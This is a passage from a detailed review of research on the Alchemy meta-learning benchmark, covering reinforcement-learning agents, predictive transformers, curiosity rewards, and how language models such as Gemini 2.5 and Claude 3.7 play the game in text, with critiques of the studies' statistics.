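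| V-MPO agent, symbolic game | Score | Potion use from first to last trial |
|---|---|---|
| No extra input | Close to the random heuristic | No reduction |
| True chemistry | Very near the ideal observer | No reduction |
| Belief state | High, somewhat below true chemistry | Clear reduction |
| Feature prediction, no extra input | Approached the ideal observer | Reduction |

Neither the unaided agent nor the agent given the true chemistry changed its behavior across trials. The unaided agent wasted potions in every trial, while the other was efficient from the start. A caption in the Alchemy paper attributes both patterns to "an inability to adapt strategies", but that description fits only the unaided agent. The other agent's behavior is better explained by the paper's footnote that an agent with full knowledge does not need diagnostic tests.

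The measure of remaining uncertainty depends only on the agent's moves and their results, not on the vector that the agent receives. An agent given the true chemistry has no uncertainty, but it uses few potions, so its moves reveal less to an observer who doesn't know the rules. The measure therefore shows that the agent did not explore, as the theory predicts.

The agent with the belief state did change its play during an episode, but the ideal observer's program was learning the chemistry for it. The program updated the belief-state vector after each informative test, and the agent could have responded with a fixed rule that used no memory of its own. The agent itself had learned when to test and when to stop testing.

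The agent trained on feature prediction with the chemistry hidden is a fairer contrast. Its input included no summary of past results, so its falling potion use must have depended on its own memory. But its training objective also differed from that of the agent given the true chemistry. The cleanest comparison would be between two agents trained on feature prediction, one with the chemistry visible and one with it hidden. Wang and colleagues trained both and plotted their scores, but their charts of potion use and uncertainty omit the agent with the chemistry visible.

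An agent that needs only four or five potions per trial from the start has little room to improve, so steady potion use across trials does not prove that it has lost the ability to learn from results. Giving the agent a false chemistry in the test would be more informative. If the vector indicated that green potions make stones large when they actually make them small, an agent that still learned from experience would choose different potions after a few failures, while one that relied only on the vector would repeat the mistake for all ten trials.

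## What models trained to predict can learn from Alchemy

Most moves in Alchemy earn no points, so an agent that learns only from its score gets little feedback. A network that learns to predict what happens next gets feedback from every move, including the useless ones. V-MPO approached the ideal observer's performance in the symbolic game once it also had to count stones and potions. Later researchers relied on prediction much more heavily, using it to learn how the whole game works, to work out the effects of potions from a list of examples, and to judge which experiments were worth doing.

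### Learning the game from random play

In *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers collected a million episodes of symbolic Alchemy from a player that picked every action at random. Wang and colleagues had trained V-MPO on a hundred times as many episodes, going by the number of steps they reported, or a thousand times as many, going by the number of episodes they reported.

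A random player scores badly but produces a lot of evidence. By a rough calculation, it uses about eight of the twelve potions in each trial before the 20 steps run out, so an episode contains around 80 potion results.

The network takes the episode's full history so far and predicts the next observation and reward. Its main part is a three-layer transformer, with half as many layers as V-MPO's. The network is never given the chemistry, either as an input or as a training target. But to predict what a yellow potion will do in trial 6, it has to use what yellow potions did in earlier trials, so any failure to infer the chemistry directly increases its prediction error.

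The network predicts the numbers in an observation one at a time, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

P(*o* | history) = P(*o*₁ | history) × P(*o*₂ | *o*₁, history) × P(*o*₃ | *o*₁, *o*₂, history) × …

A stone's features do not change independently. Suppose a player who knows that the cube is unrotated and complete applies an unfamiliar potion to a small, purple, pointed stone. The stone has a one in six chance of turning blue and a one in six chance of becoming large, but it cannot do both. A network that predicted each feature separately would give the impossible large, blue stone a chance of one in 36. To avoid this error, the team added a small GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, which produces the features in order. Removing the GRU made the predictions worse.

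Training the network took two days on one graphics card.

### Searching with the predictions

The network only predicts, so a separate program has to choose the moves. Pinon and colleagues adapted a tree search from earlier work on chess, Go and Atari games. Before each move, the program builds a tree of imagined futures by repeating three steps:

1. It follows the tree from the present situation, picking promising moves, until it reaches a move it has not yet tried there.
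2. It asks the network for three possible results of that move and adds them to the tree, merging any that are the same.
3. It adds the predicted reward to its value estimates for all the moves that led there.

Each round of these steps is one expansion. In the first step, the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + (1/40) × √N / (1 + N(*a*)) × (0.57 + log((17.15 + N) / 16.15))

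Q(*a*) is the average return found so far after move *a*, N(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried *a* at that point in the tree, N is the total for all moves there, and 40 is the number of actions. The second part of the formula is large for moves the search has rarely tried. When the expansions run out, the program plays one of the moves it tried most often.

The search adds each simulated result to the history that the network takes as input. If it simulates a green potion turning a purple stone blue, a network that has learned the potion pairs will then predict that a red potion would turn the stone purple again. The search can therefore value a test for what its result would make possible. The ideal observer's calculation has the same form, but it takes its probabilities from an explicit list of chemistries.

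| Expansions per move | Mean episode score | Standard error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 | 1.6 | −48% |
| 500 | 161.8 | 3.9 | 12% |
| 1,250 | 207.1 | 3.5 | 44% |
| 2,500 | 220.5 | 3.2 | 54% |
| 5,000 | 229.5 | 3.9 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 251.5 | 4.5 | 76% |

With 500 expansions, the program scored slightly more than V-MPO's 155.4, and with 10,000 it scored almost 100 points more.

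### What the network knew and what the search added

The network is the same in every row of the table, so the entire 172-point rise comes from searching more. With 100 expansions and 40 possible actions, the search can try each action only two or three times, so it barely reaches past the next move. It also assigns zero value to anything beyond the edge of the tree. Because only banking a stone earns points, a shallow search can favor banking a stone worth 1 immediately over improving it. The score of 79.3 fits this explanation, since it is not far above the roughly 67.5 points earned by banking positive stones without using any potions.

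An accurate model of the game is therefore not enough to play it well. The search also depends on the model, because a plan built on wrong predictions will fail. A score of 251.5 is good evidence that the network's predictions reflected much of the current chemistry. Pinon and colleagues did not run the same search with a network that could not see earlier potion results. That test would measure how many of the points depend on inference and how many on careful planning with the stones' visible values.

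The best score is 33 points below the ideal observer's. Prediction errors, too small a search tree, or the limit of three imagined results per move could each explain part of the gap. The team also tuned the search for 1,250 expansions and kept those settings for the larger searches. They write that the gains shrink too fast to reach the best possible score, but the table doesn't clearly support this, because the last doubling of the search added 22 points, more than either of the two before it.

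The search takes a lot of computation. At 10,000 expansions, the program uses up to six million predictions per episode (10,000 × 3 × 200), whereas V-MPO runs its network once per move.

Pinon and colleagues also replaced the transformer with a three-layer GRU and compared prediction errors. Nobody can predict which stones and potions will appear in the next trial, so they separately measured the error in predicting what a potion would do to a stone. It was 0.066 for the transformer and 0.11 for the GRU, about two thirds higher. This suggests that the transformer is better at finding relevant results in a long history. It is unclear how close 0.066 is to the best possible error, because the comparison doesn't include the ideal observer's. That error would be above zero, since early tests are uncertain for any player. The team also didn't test how well the search would perform with the GRU's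 predictions.

A transformer memory alone cannot explain the higher scores, since V-MPO had one too. The two systems differ in what they learned from and in how they chose moves. Pinon and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that learning a model can take far fewer samples than learning a policy directly when each part of the environment depends on only a few others. Alchemy meets this condition because using a potion affects only that potion and one stone.

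### Filling in a missing pair of potions

A game score is an indirect measure of what a network has inferred. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) tested inference without the gameplay. They gave a small transformer, with about 2 million parameters, a list of example transitions from one chemistry. Each example consists of a stone, the potion or potions applied to it, and the resulting stone. A query then contains a stone and one or more potions, and the network has to name the resulting stone. There are 108 possible answers, one for each combination of three colours, three sizes, three shapes and four values.

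They used only chemistries with no missing edges. They counted 1,571 of these and held out a tenth for validation. The game's published rules allow only 1,536 (6 × 8 × 8 × 4), so the set may contain duplicates.

In the main task, the researchers hide every example that involves one pair of potion colours, then ask the network about a potion from that pair. In the chemistry worked through earlier, green and red change colour, yellow and orange change size, and turquoise and pink change shape. If the researchers hide the yellow and orange examples, the remaining 16 connect the four small stones to each other and the four large stones to each other, but none connects a small stone to a large one. The network must then predict what a yellow potion does to a small, purple, pointed stone.

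The network can work out the missing potion's effect from the structure of the cube. Among the small stones, only the purple, pointed one responds to both the green and pink potions, and the same is true among the large stones. Potions act along parallel edges, so the missing potion must turn one of these two stones into the other. In an unrotated chemistry, the network could simply look for the large stone with the same colour and shape. Matching the responses also works in a rotated chemistry, where a potion may change two features at once.

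The task does not test every invariant rule. The query always uses a potion that works on the given stone, so any colour missing from the examples would give the same answer. The network must learn that potions act in parallel, but it can answer without learning that yellow and orange are opposites.

The transformers that Mittal and colleagues trained on Alchemy predicted transitions fairly well in chemistries that combined familiar parts in new ways, whether or not they had to summarise the examples first. This doesn't show whether they inferred the chemistry or compared the query with similar examples. Hiding a pair of potion colours from the examples makes such comparison harder, because no example shows the potion in the query.

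### The order in which the network learned

The network's accuracy did not rise smoothly. It stayed level for many passes through the training data, called epochs, and then jumped. To find out what the network had learned at each jump, Saha and colleagues split its accuracy into three parts:

P(correct) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(correct | A and B)

A means that the network's answer is one of the eight stones in the current chemistry, and B means that it is in the correct half of those eight, such as the large stones when the query stone is small. A network that had learned only A would guess among all eight stones and be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

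| Epochs, approximately | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 20–100 | To answer with one of the eight stones in the chemistry |
| 100–240 | To pick the right stone whenever its answer was in the correct half |
| 220–320 | To pick the correct half |

A network could identify the right stone within a half before it could tell which half was right. Saha and colleagues trace this to the stones' values. A potion moves a stone only one step along the cube, so a stone worth 15 can only become one worth 1, and a stone worth −3 can only become one worth −1. A network can use this to narrow down the answer without having learned what the potions do.

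Suppose the query applies an orange potion to the large, blue, pointed stone worth 15. Three stones are worth 1, all one step away. The correct answer is the small, blue, pointed stone, and the other two are large. If the network picks one of the three at random, it chooses the correct half, the small stones, only a third of the time, which is worse than the one-half expected by chance. Whenever it picks a stone in that half, though, it is right, because only one of the three candidates is small. The network's measured accuracy at choosing the correct half dipped during this period and recovered once the network stopped relying on the shortcut.

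The results for different stones support this explanation. A stone worth 1 can become one worth 15 or −1. Four stones in the chemistry have those values, so the shortcut leaves four candidates instead of three. The network learned queries about stones worth 1 or −1 more slowly than queries about stones worth 15 or −3.

### Removing the values

Saha and colleagues then tested saved copies of the network from every epoch with some of the values hidden. They hid a value by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word, replacing its internal code with zeros, or blocking the network's attention to it.

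When the researchers hid only the query stone's value, accuracy still rose above 40 per cent but never reached 100. The order of learning also changed, and the network now learned to identify the correct half before the exact stone. The query stone's value was still available in the examples, but the network did not fully recover it. The researchers conclude that the network had two ways to narrow down the answer and could fall back on the halves when it couldn't use the values.

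When the researchers hid every value, accuracy fell below 10 per cent. This drop does not show how much the network relied on values to work out the potions' effects, although the researchers take it as confirmation that the network needed them. A correct answer has to include the resulting stone's value, and even a perfect reasoner could only guess that value with all the others hidden. The guess would be right at most three times in eight, because no value belongs to more than three of the eight stones.

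In another experiment, the researchers froze one layer of the network partway through training and let the rest continue to learn. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the network had learned to limit its predictions to the eight stones delayed the later stages of learning, and sometimes prevented them. Freezing the layer that encodes the input words made much less difference. The later stages therefore required further changes inside the transformer after the first stage.

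### Combining steps and taking them apart

Saha and colleagues also varied the number of potions. In the composition task, the examples show all 24 single steps in a chemistry, and the query applies two to five potions in a row. In the decomposition task, the examples show only the combined result of two to five potions, and the query applies a single potion.

An example shows why decomposition takes more reasoning. Suppose green followed by yellow turns a small, purple, pointed stone into a large, blue, pointed one. Green might have changed the colour or the size. If green followed by turquoise turns a small, purple, round stone into a small, blue, pointed one, then green must change the colour, because that is the only change the two results share.

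In the composition task, longer queries did not take longer to learn. The networks first learned to limit their answers to the eight stones, then to pick a stone that was the right number of steps away, and finally to pick the exact one. In the decomposition task, networks took longer to learn as the sequences got longer. Their accuracy stayed at 12.5 per cent for a long time because they had not learned which four stones a given potion might produce. Once they learned this, they soon learned to give the exact answer.

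Composition may have been so easy because the cubes were complete. With no edges missing, every potion sets one coordinate, so the last potion used from each colour pair determines the result and a network can ignore the rest of the route. With missing edges, a potion partway through the route may fail, so the network would have to follow each step. The composition result may not apply to the three quarters of ordinary Alchemy episodes that have missing edges.

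When the decomposition task's sequences grow from two potions to five, the number of examples rises from 48 to 240 and the input grows from 581 to 3,605 words and symbols. The longer input may partly explain the slower learning. Alchemy players also rarely need the skill this task tests, because the game shows the stone after every potion.

These learning curves come from the fastest successful runs. Of seven learning rates, only one got networks through even the first stage. At that rate, the researchers ran each task 54 times, with three random starting points and 18 combinations of other settings. All the networks in the hidden-pair task learned to stay within the chemistry and to find the right stone within a half, but only about 7 per cent, or four of the 54, learned to pick the correct half within 1,000 epochs. Success rates in the other tasks also varied widely:

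| Runs that reached the final stage | 2 potions | 3 potions | 4 potions | 5 potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 30% | 48% | 70% | 30% |
| Decomposition | 100% | 44% | 30% | 13% |

Training succeeded more often when models had to take two-step sequences apart than when they had to compose sequences of any length. The contrast Saha and colleagues draw between the two tasks therefore applies to how learning time grows with sequence length in successful runs, but not to how often training succeeds.

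In the hidden-pair task, the networks received a correct answer for every query during training. Some copies of the same design solved the task completely, but most of the others stopped at a partial solution. A direct training signal for inference makes it possible to learn the hidden structure but doesn't guarantee it.

### Rewarding experiments for what they reveal

In both of these studies, the network had no part in choosing its training data. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose the experiments. They first trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the results of random experiments in many different chemistries. They then froze it and trained a second network, the policy, to pick experiments that help the transformer predict better.

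Their version of Alchemy has no points, trials or cauldron. An episode starts with one random example of a transition and then allows five steps. At each step, the policy chooses any stone, not just the one it last changed, and any potion, and receives the result. If the current chemistry has no rule for that stone and potion, the program reports this and the stone stays the same. Afterwards, the researchers measure how much probability the predictor assigns to ten other transitions from the same chemistry.

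The ideal reward would be the information gained about the chemistry, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief state. Calculating this requires an explicit list of possible chemistries, which most environments do not provide. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore tested rewards that need only the predictor's probabilities. Let *x*ₜ be the result of experiment *t*, and *h*ₜ the record before that result, including the choice of experiment *t*. P is the predictor's probability.

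- **Surprise** is −log P(*x*ₜ | *h*ₜ). It is high when the predictor considered the result unlikely.
- **Learning progress** is log P(*x*ₜ again | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ, same experiment) − log P(*x*ₜ | *h*ₜ). It measures how much better the predictor would do if the policy repeated the experiment.
- **Help with later predictions** is the sum, over all later experiments *k*, of log P(*x*ₖ | *h*ₖ) − log P(*x*ₖ | *h*ₖ with *x*ₜ hidden). It measures how much worse the later predictions would be without this result.

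Without noise, surprise is an excellent reward because it equals the information gained. If the predictor gives a result a probability of one in eight, the chemistries that predict that result have one eighth of the total probability. Seeing the result rules out all the other chemistries, so 3 bits of surprise bring exactly 3 bits of information. In the noiseless version of Alchemy, the policies trained on surprise and on help with later predictions both did well, followed by the one trained on learning progress. With a perfect predictor, learning progress would equal surprise here, because a repeated experiment always gives the same result. Any difference between the surprise and learning-progress policies must therefore come from errors in the predictor or variation in training.

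### Why surprise failed with noise

The noisy version has one bad stone type in each episode, and applying any potion to it produces a random stone. If all 108 stones are equally likely, each result has a surprise of log₂ 108, or about 6.8 bits, however often the policy repeats the experiment. An ordinary experiment stops being surprising once the predictor has learned its result. A policy trained to maximize surprise therefore gets the most by returning to the bad stone, even though this reveals nothing about the potions.

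Elmoznino and colleagues prove the general relation:

average surprise = information gained + entropy of the noise

The second term does not shrink as the agent learns. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching static because it can never predict the next image. The other two rewards avoid most of this problem because a random result from the bad stone does not make the same result more likely next time or help predict what potions do to other stones.

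In the noisy version, the policy trained on surprise did worse than one that picked experiments at random. That baseline is very low, because on a complete cube only 24 of the 648 possible stone-potion pairs produce a change, so uniformly random choices would succeed less than 4 per cent of the time. The policy trained to help with later predictions did best. The researchers found the same failure of surprise in a noisy version of the code-breaking game Mastermind and in a task that involved estimating an unknown function. In that task, the policy's surprise reward rose during training while its measured knowledge of the function fell.

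The two better rewards are also inaccurate. On average, learning progress overstates the information gained, while help with later predictions understates it, because a result gets credit only if it helps predict experiments the policy runs later, and a five-step episode leaves room for few of these. This underestimate disappears as episodes get longer.

These guarantees depend on being free to choose the starting stone. In ordinary Alchemy, a potion changes a stone already on the table, and the next potion acts on the changed stone. The learning-progress reward requires a prediction for a repeat of the same experiment, but the stone is no longer in its original state. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in general environments of this kind, no reward calculated from finitely many of the predictor's probabilities always equals the information gained. The proof covers environments where chance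 affects the results, so it does not rule out a good reward of this type for the standard game, where potions have fixed effects.

### The parts of the problem that prediction solved

The three studies divide the work of choosing tests, inferring the chemistry and planning for points in different ways.

| Study | Who chooses the tests | What infers the potions' effects | What plans for points |
|---|---|---|---|
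| Pinon and colleagues | A random player in training, the search program in play | A network trained to predict | The search program |
| Saha and colleagues | The researchers | A network trained to predict | Nothing, as there are no points |
| Elmoznino and colleagues | A policy trained on information-based rewards | A separate network trained to predict | Nothing, as there are no points |

In every case, the network that makes the inference learned from prediction errors. None of these networks needed examples of good play, and two learned from actions chosen at random. Fairly small transformers can therefore learn the rules that all chemistries share, and data from unskilled play can be enough as long as training rewards accurate predictions about potions. V-MPO is therefore unlikely to have failed because its early, unskilled play contained too little information.

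None of these studies trained an agent to do all three jobs by maximising the game's score. Pinon and colleagues' network predicts rewards but never learns to increase them, and a hand-written program turns its predictions into moves. For comparison, Elmoznino and colleagues trained one policy on the accuracy of the final predictions rather than on the game's score.

An obvious next experiment would be to pretrain V-MPO's network to predict random play, then train it on points alone. If the agent began to use fewer potions in later trials, that would suggest its main difficulty had been forming a memory of the chemistry. If it still played like the random heuristic, the difficulty would more likely be in learning to act on what it remembered.

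## How language models fare at Alchemy in text

Large language models have already had similar training on other material. Their developers train them to predict text, then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. Alchemy can test whether the general abilities they gain from this training are enough to work out a chemistry that is new to them.

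In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had four language models play Alchemy in text. Jane Wang, first author of the 2021 Alchemy paper, also worked on this one. The first version, posted in December 2024 as *Can Foundation Models Actively Gather Information in Interactive Environments to Test Hypotheses?* (Ke, Sawyer and colleagues, 2024), covered only Google's Gemini 1.5 models on simpler games. A 2025 revision added the Alchemy experiments.

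### The text game and its prompts

The four models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o. All except ChatGPT-4o reason at length before they answer. The researchers did not train any of them on the game. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can learn about the current episode only from its context, the text it receives before each move. Any improvement during an episode is therefore inner learning, as it would have been for V-MPO.

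The program describes each stone in words, for example as purple, small and pointy with a reward of −1, and lists the potions by number and colour. The model either names a stone and then a potion or the cauldron, or ends the trial. A trial lasts at most 20 steps. Some edges of the cube may be missing.

The potions' positions in the list still change from trial to trial, which may have hurt V-MPO's performance. But in the text game the colour's name appears next to each number, so a language model can easily find the pink potions. The prompt gives only two values for each feature, such as small and large, so the text game probably leaves out the rotated cubes, in which features also take middle values.

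The basic prompt explains that potions change stones and that the aim is to raise the stones' value before putting them in the cauldron. It adds that the game may have other rules. The researchers then varied two kinds of help:

- **Rules.** A longer prompt adds that stones are worth between −3 and 15, that potion colours come in three opposite pairs, and that a given potion always has the same effect on a given kind of stone.
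- **Summaries.** After each trial, the model writes a summary based on that trial and its previous summary. During the next trial it sees only this summary and the moves made so far in the trial. Without summaries, it sees the full record of the episode.

The longer prompt includes only some of Alchemy's invariant rules. It leaves out that a potion acts along parallel edges and that missing edges follow a pattern.

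Each model played ten episodes of ten trials with each combination of help. The researchers divided every score by what the oracle would have earned with the same stones and potions. On this scale, based on the average scores from 2021, the random heuristic scores about 0.51 and the ideal observer about 0.99.

### Scores with and without help

Sawyer and colleagues plot the scores but don't list the values. They do report which differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20.

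| Help | Scores | Significant improvement during the episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 and, by a smaller margin, o4-mini beat the random heuristic; Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4o did not | None of the models |
| Rules | Much higher for Claude 3.7, o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, slightly higher for Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 |
| Summaries | Higher for all four, but by less than with the rules | Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, ChatGPT-4o |
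| Both | Almost the same as with the rules alone, slightly higher for ChatGPT-4o | Similar to either kind of help alone |

When the models weren't told the rules, they were at a disadvantage against the random heuristic, which is programmed with the highest stone value, 15. A model that has never seen a stone worth more than 1 might score it at that value instead of trying to improve it. This makes Gemini's and o4-mini's scores more impressive. It also means that some of the benefit of stating the rules may have come from telling the models the highest value.

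To find out which of three pieces of information about the rules mattered, the researchers removed them from the longer prompt one at a time, without using summaries. Gemini's score fell little even when they removed all three. Claude did as well with any two as with all three, but much worse with none. The colour pairs helped o4-mini more than the other two pieces did. ChatGPT-4o no longer scored significantly above the random heuristic after losing any one piece.

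The models also made mistakes unrelated to the chemistry. The random heuristic never puts a stone with a negative value in the cauldron, but all four models sometimes did, usually in fewer than 10 per cent of trials. When Claude had the rules, it did so in 20 to 25 per cent of trials, even though it scored well overall, and the researchers could not explain why. The stone's value was in the text Claude had just received, so it could have avoided these losses without inferring anything.

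Choosing informative tests does not seem to have been the main difficulty. The same study also used Feature World, a simpler game in which an object's properties, such as being red, determine whether it gives a reward. When one property determined the reward, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 found a rewarding object about as reliably as an optimal player with the same number of tries. When the reward depended on two properties together, most models did clearly worse, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal. Feature World is a limited guide to Alchemy, however, because picking up an object there doesn't change it or use anything up.

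### An episode played by Gemini

Sawyer and colleagues print parts of one episode that Gemini 2.5 played with summaries but without the rules. Trial 1 began with three stones:

- small, purple and pointed, worth −1;
- small, blue and pointed, worth 1;
- large, purple and pointed, worth 1.

A player who knows how Alchemy assigns values can identify the best possible stone before using a potion. The first stone is worth −1, so exactly one of its three features is the better option. The other two stones show that blue is better than purple and that large is better than small. Pointed must then be the better shape, so a large, blue, pointed stone is worth 15.

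Gemini's summary after trial 1 gave 1 as the highest value it had seen and listed the large, blue, pointed stone among those worth 1. It had corrected this by trial 5, when it banked a stone already worth 15 and used a yellow and a green potion to raise a second one to 15. The available potions could not raise the third stone above −1 without giving up more points elsewhere, so even the oracle could not have earned more than Gemini's 30 points.

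Gemini then experimented on the worthless third stone without losing points. This is sensible play, but it makes the number of potions used a less reliable sign of how much a player knows.

The summary from trial 5 correctly includes the rule that turquoise potions make small purple stones large, but it still includes the false claim that pink potions have no effect on anything. Pink and turquoise are a pair, so a pink potion must make a large purple stone small. Gemini had learned enough of the chemistry to play a perfect trial, but it had not worked out that the colours come in pairs. This is only one episode, but it shows that a model can learn much of a chemistry without learning the rules that all chemistries share.

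### When the chemistry changes without warning

In another experiment, each model played 20 trials in a row, and the researchers changed the chemistry after the tenth without telling the model. The models wrote summaries. The prompt included the range of values and the colour pairs, but not the statement that a potion always has the same effect, which the change would have made false.

After the change, scores for Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 fell and then returned to their earlier level. o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o did no better than the random heuristic after the change, even though ChatGPT-4o had scored well and improved during the first ten trials. Of three older models without a separate reasoning step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo played at the heuristic's level throughout.

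Without summaries or rules, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 did not recover after the chemistry changed. The researchers removed both at once, so it is unclear which one the models needed. Summaries may matter more, because a model can delete an outdated entry from a summary, while the full record still contains ten trials of evidence for the old chemistry.

This experiment also goes beyond the standard game, where the chemistry never changes during an episode. The ideal observer would fail it, because results from two different chemistries would soon rule out every chemistry it considers possible. To recover, a player has to consider that the chemistry may have changed.

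### Two meanings of meta-learning

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that summaries enable "an emergent meta-learning process". They define meta-learning as getting better at new tasks through experience with other tasks of the same kind, and measure it by improvement from trial to trial within an episode, so each trial counts as a new task.

In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues treat each chemistry as a task, with one chemistry per episode. They describe finding and using the rules that hold in every episode as "the essence of the meta-learning problem". A player that works out what green potions do in the current episode has learned within the task. It has meta-learned, in their sense, if it learned from earlier episodes that red potions will do the opposite of green ones.

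The main experiments on language models cannot detect meta-learning in the sense used in the 2021 Alchemy paper. The researchers cleared the context after every episode and never changed the weights, so a model had no way to carry a rule from one chemistry to the next. The improvement they measured is learning within an episode.

The researchers argue that summaries also teach the models the invariant rules. Models that already had the rules gained little from writing summaries, which would make sense if the summaries supplied much the same information. But the two kinds of help could also work in different ways and bring a model up to the same limit, set by planning errors or careless banking. Gemini's mistake about pink potions is weak evidence against the researchers' interpretation.

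A minor experiment in the appendix comes closer to the 2021 meaning. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash up to four records of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the first trial of other episodes, each with a different chemistry. The models then played five trials of a new episode. One example helped Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly, and more examples didn't help further. ChatGPT-4o did worse with one or two examples than with none. But four trials are very little experience compared with the millions of episodes V-MPO had, and neither model was among the strongest.

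Training a language model across many tasks would be a fuller test. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes one such method, LaMer, which rewards a model for its results over several attempts at a task and has it reflect on its mistakes between attempts. It outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 per cent on the puzzle Sokoban, 14 per cent on MineSweeper and 19 per cent on a simulated shopping site. Nobody appears to have tried it on Alchemy.

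### Problems with measuring improvement

Sawyer and colleagues calculate improvement as the average score in the last five trials minus the score in the first. A player that learns quickly can do badly on this measure, because it already scores well in trial 1.

The ideal observer is the clearest example. Over a whole episode in the 2021 study, it scored 4.1 points less than the oracle, which averaged 28.85 points per trial. Even if the ideal observer lost all 4.1 points in trial 1 and then matched the oracle, its improvement would be only

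4.1 / 28.85 ≈ 0.14

A slower player that rose from 0.5 in the first trial to 0.9 in the last five would improve by 0.4, almost three times as much. Over ten episodes, an average improvement of 0.14 would be statistically significant only if its standard deviation between episodes were below about 0.2. Even the best possible inner learning could therefore produce no significant improvement.

None of the four models improved significantly without help. In a footnote, the researchers write that Gemini, the strongest player, seems to have learned enough in the first trial to play well and then failed to improve further. The other three models started low and stayed low.

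The models differed more in potion use than in score. With summaries, Gemini cut its potion use much more than the other models did, although its score rose only a little. Claude also cut its potion use more than ChatGPT-4o did. V-MPO had shown no such reduction.

Dividing by the oracle's score also makes the results sensitive to luck. In trial 1 of the printed episode, there was no green potion and, according to Gemini's summary, turquoise potions worked only on purple stones. No stone could therefore become large, blue and pointed, so the oracle could have earned only 3 points, 1 for each stone. A player who banked three stones worth 1 would get a perfect score, however little it knew, and have no room to improve. Losing one point would lower the score by a third in such a trial, but by only about 2 per cent in a trial where the oracle earns 45. The first trial makes up half of the comparison,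 so this luck can strongly affect the result.

A model can also improve without learning what any potion does. If it banks stones worth 1 in the first trial, later sees one worth 15, and then keeps trying potions until it gets another, its score will rise. It has learned something about the game, but a player using potions at random could improve in the same way. Comparing each model with the ideal observer trial by trial, or counting avoidable wasted potions as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, would show more directly what the model had inferred.

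### What ten episodes can show

Alchemy scores vary a lot between episodes. The standard errors that Wang and colleagues published for 1,000 episodes imply a standard deviation of about 50 points, so an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 16 points. If a model's scores varied independently of the random heuristic's, the model would need to beat the heuristic by about 50 points for the difference to be significant, which is more than a third of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer.

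The real threshold is probably lower, because Sawyer and colleagues compared the two players in pairs and divided their scores by the oracle's, which removes some of the variation. Still, Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4o may have inferred something even though they didn't beat the heuristic without help.

Sawyer and colleagues say the 2021 agents did not significantly outperform the heuristic, but that comparison also depends on sample size. V-MPO's small lead was significant over 1,000 episodes, but a lead that size would be almost impossible to detect in ten.

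Another weakness of the evidence on summaries is that it rests largely on which models improved significantly with them and which did so without them. A result just above the significance threshold and another just below it may hardly differ, so a direct test of the difference between the two conditions would be more convincing. The researchers also ran 16 tests of improvement, one for each of four models under each of four combinations of help, and about one would be significant by chance even if no model ever improved. The pattern across three models makes a real benefit likely, but its size is uncertain.

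### Whether the models already knew the game

DeepMind published Alchemy's rules and code in 2021, so the models' training data may have included them. The models could have learned the invariant rules this way, but not the answers, because the program draws a new chemistry for each episode. If they did learn the rules, their scores without help would partly reflect prior knowledge of the game.

Sawyer and colleagues questioned the models and found that they knew little about Alchemy in general and nothing about the colour pairs or the highest and lowest values. A model may fail to state a fact that still influences its play, but the scores also suggest that the models lacked this knowledge. Three of the four did much better once the prompt included the rules, which would be less likely if they had already been using those rules. Gemini gained little, but its summaries in the printed episode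 show that it did not know the top value after trial 1 or the effect of pink potions after trial 5.

General knowledge is harder to exclude. The language models were trained on many descriptions of experiments, potions and games, and probably predict that a potion will have the same effect when used again. V-MPO had to learn even that from reward. The language models' results therefore show that a network can infer much of a chemistry without practice on Alchemy, but not which part of its earlier training gave it that ability.

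### Newer models

No Alchemy scores appear to exist for language models released in 2026. Several papers involve games that are easy to confuse with DeepMind's. In *Connect the Dots*, a 2026 paper on training language-model agents, "Alchemy" is a crafting game in which the player combines elements according to fixed recipes and never uses them up. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses Little Alchemy 2, another game about combining elements. *Hypothesis Network Planned Exploration for Rapid Meta-Reinforcement Learning Adaptation* (2023) does use a natural-language version of DeepMind's game, but the player is a meta-RL agent that uses a small language model only to convert descriptions into numbers. Each potion also affects the same feature in every episode, which removes much of what a player normally has to discover.

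The closest recent evidence comes from other games with hidden rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes PrimordialSoup, in which a player discovers reaction recipes and plans how to use limited resources over five episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score of 100 in every run, on average in the third episode, and its mean score was 85.8. The best human player scored 100 from the first episode. The benchmark reports a learning gain of 35.5 for Astra and none for the human, who started at the maximum and could not improve. Unlike Alchemy, this game keeps the same recipes throughout, so it tests learning within one task.

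ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to infer the rules of unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored far higher on it than two other 2026 models, and that Anthropic has not explained the gain. Current models would therefore probably play Alchemy better than those of 2025, but nobody seems to have published a measurement.

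## Why reward alone did not teach the agents to infer

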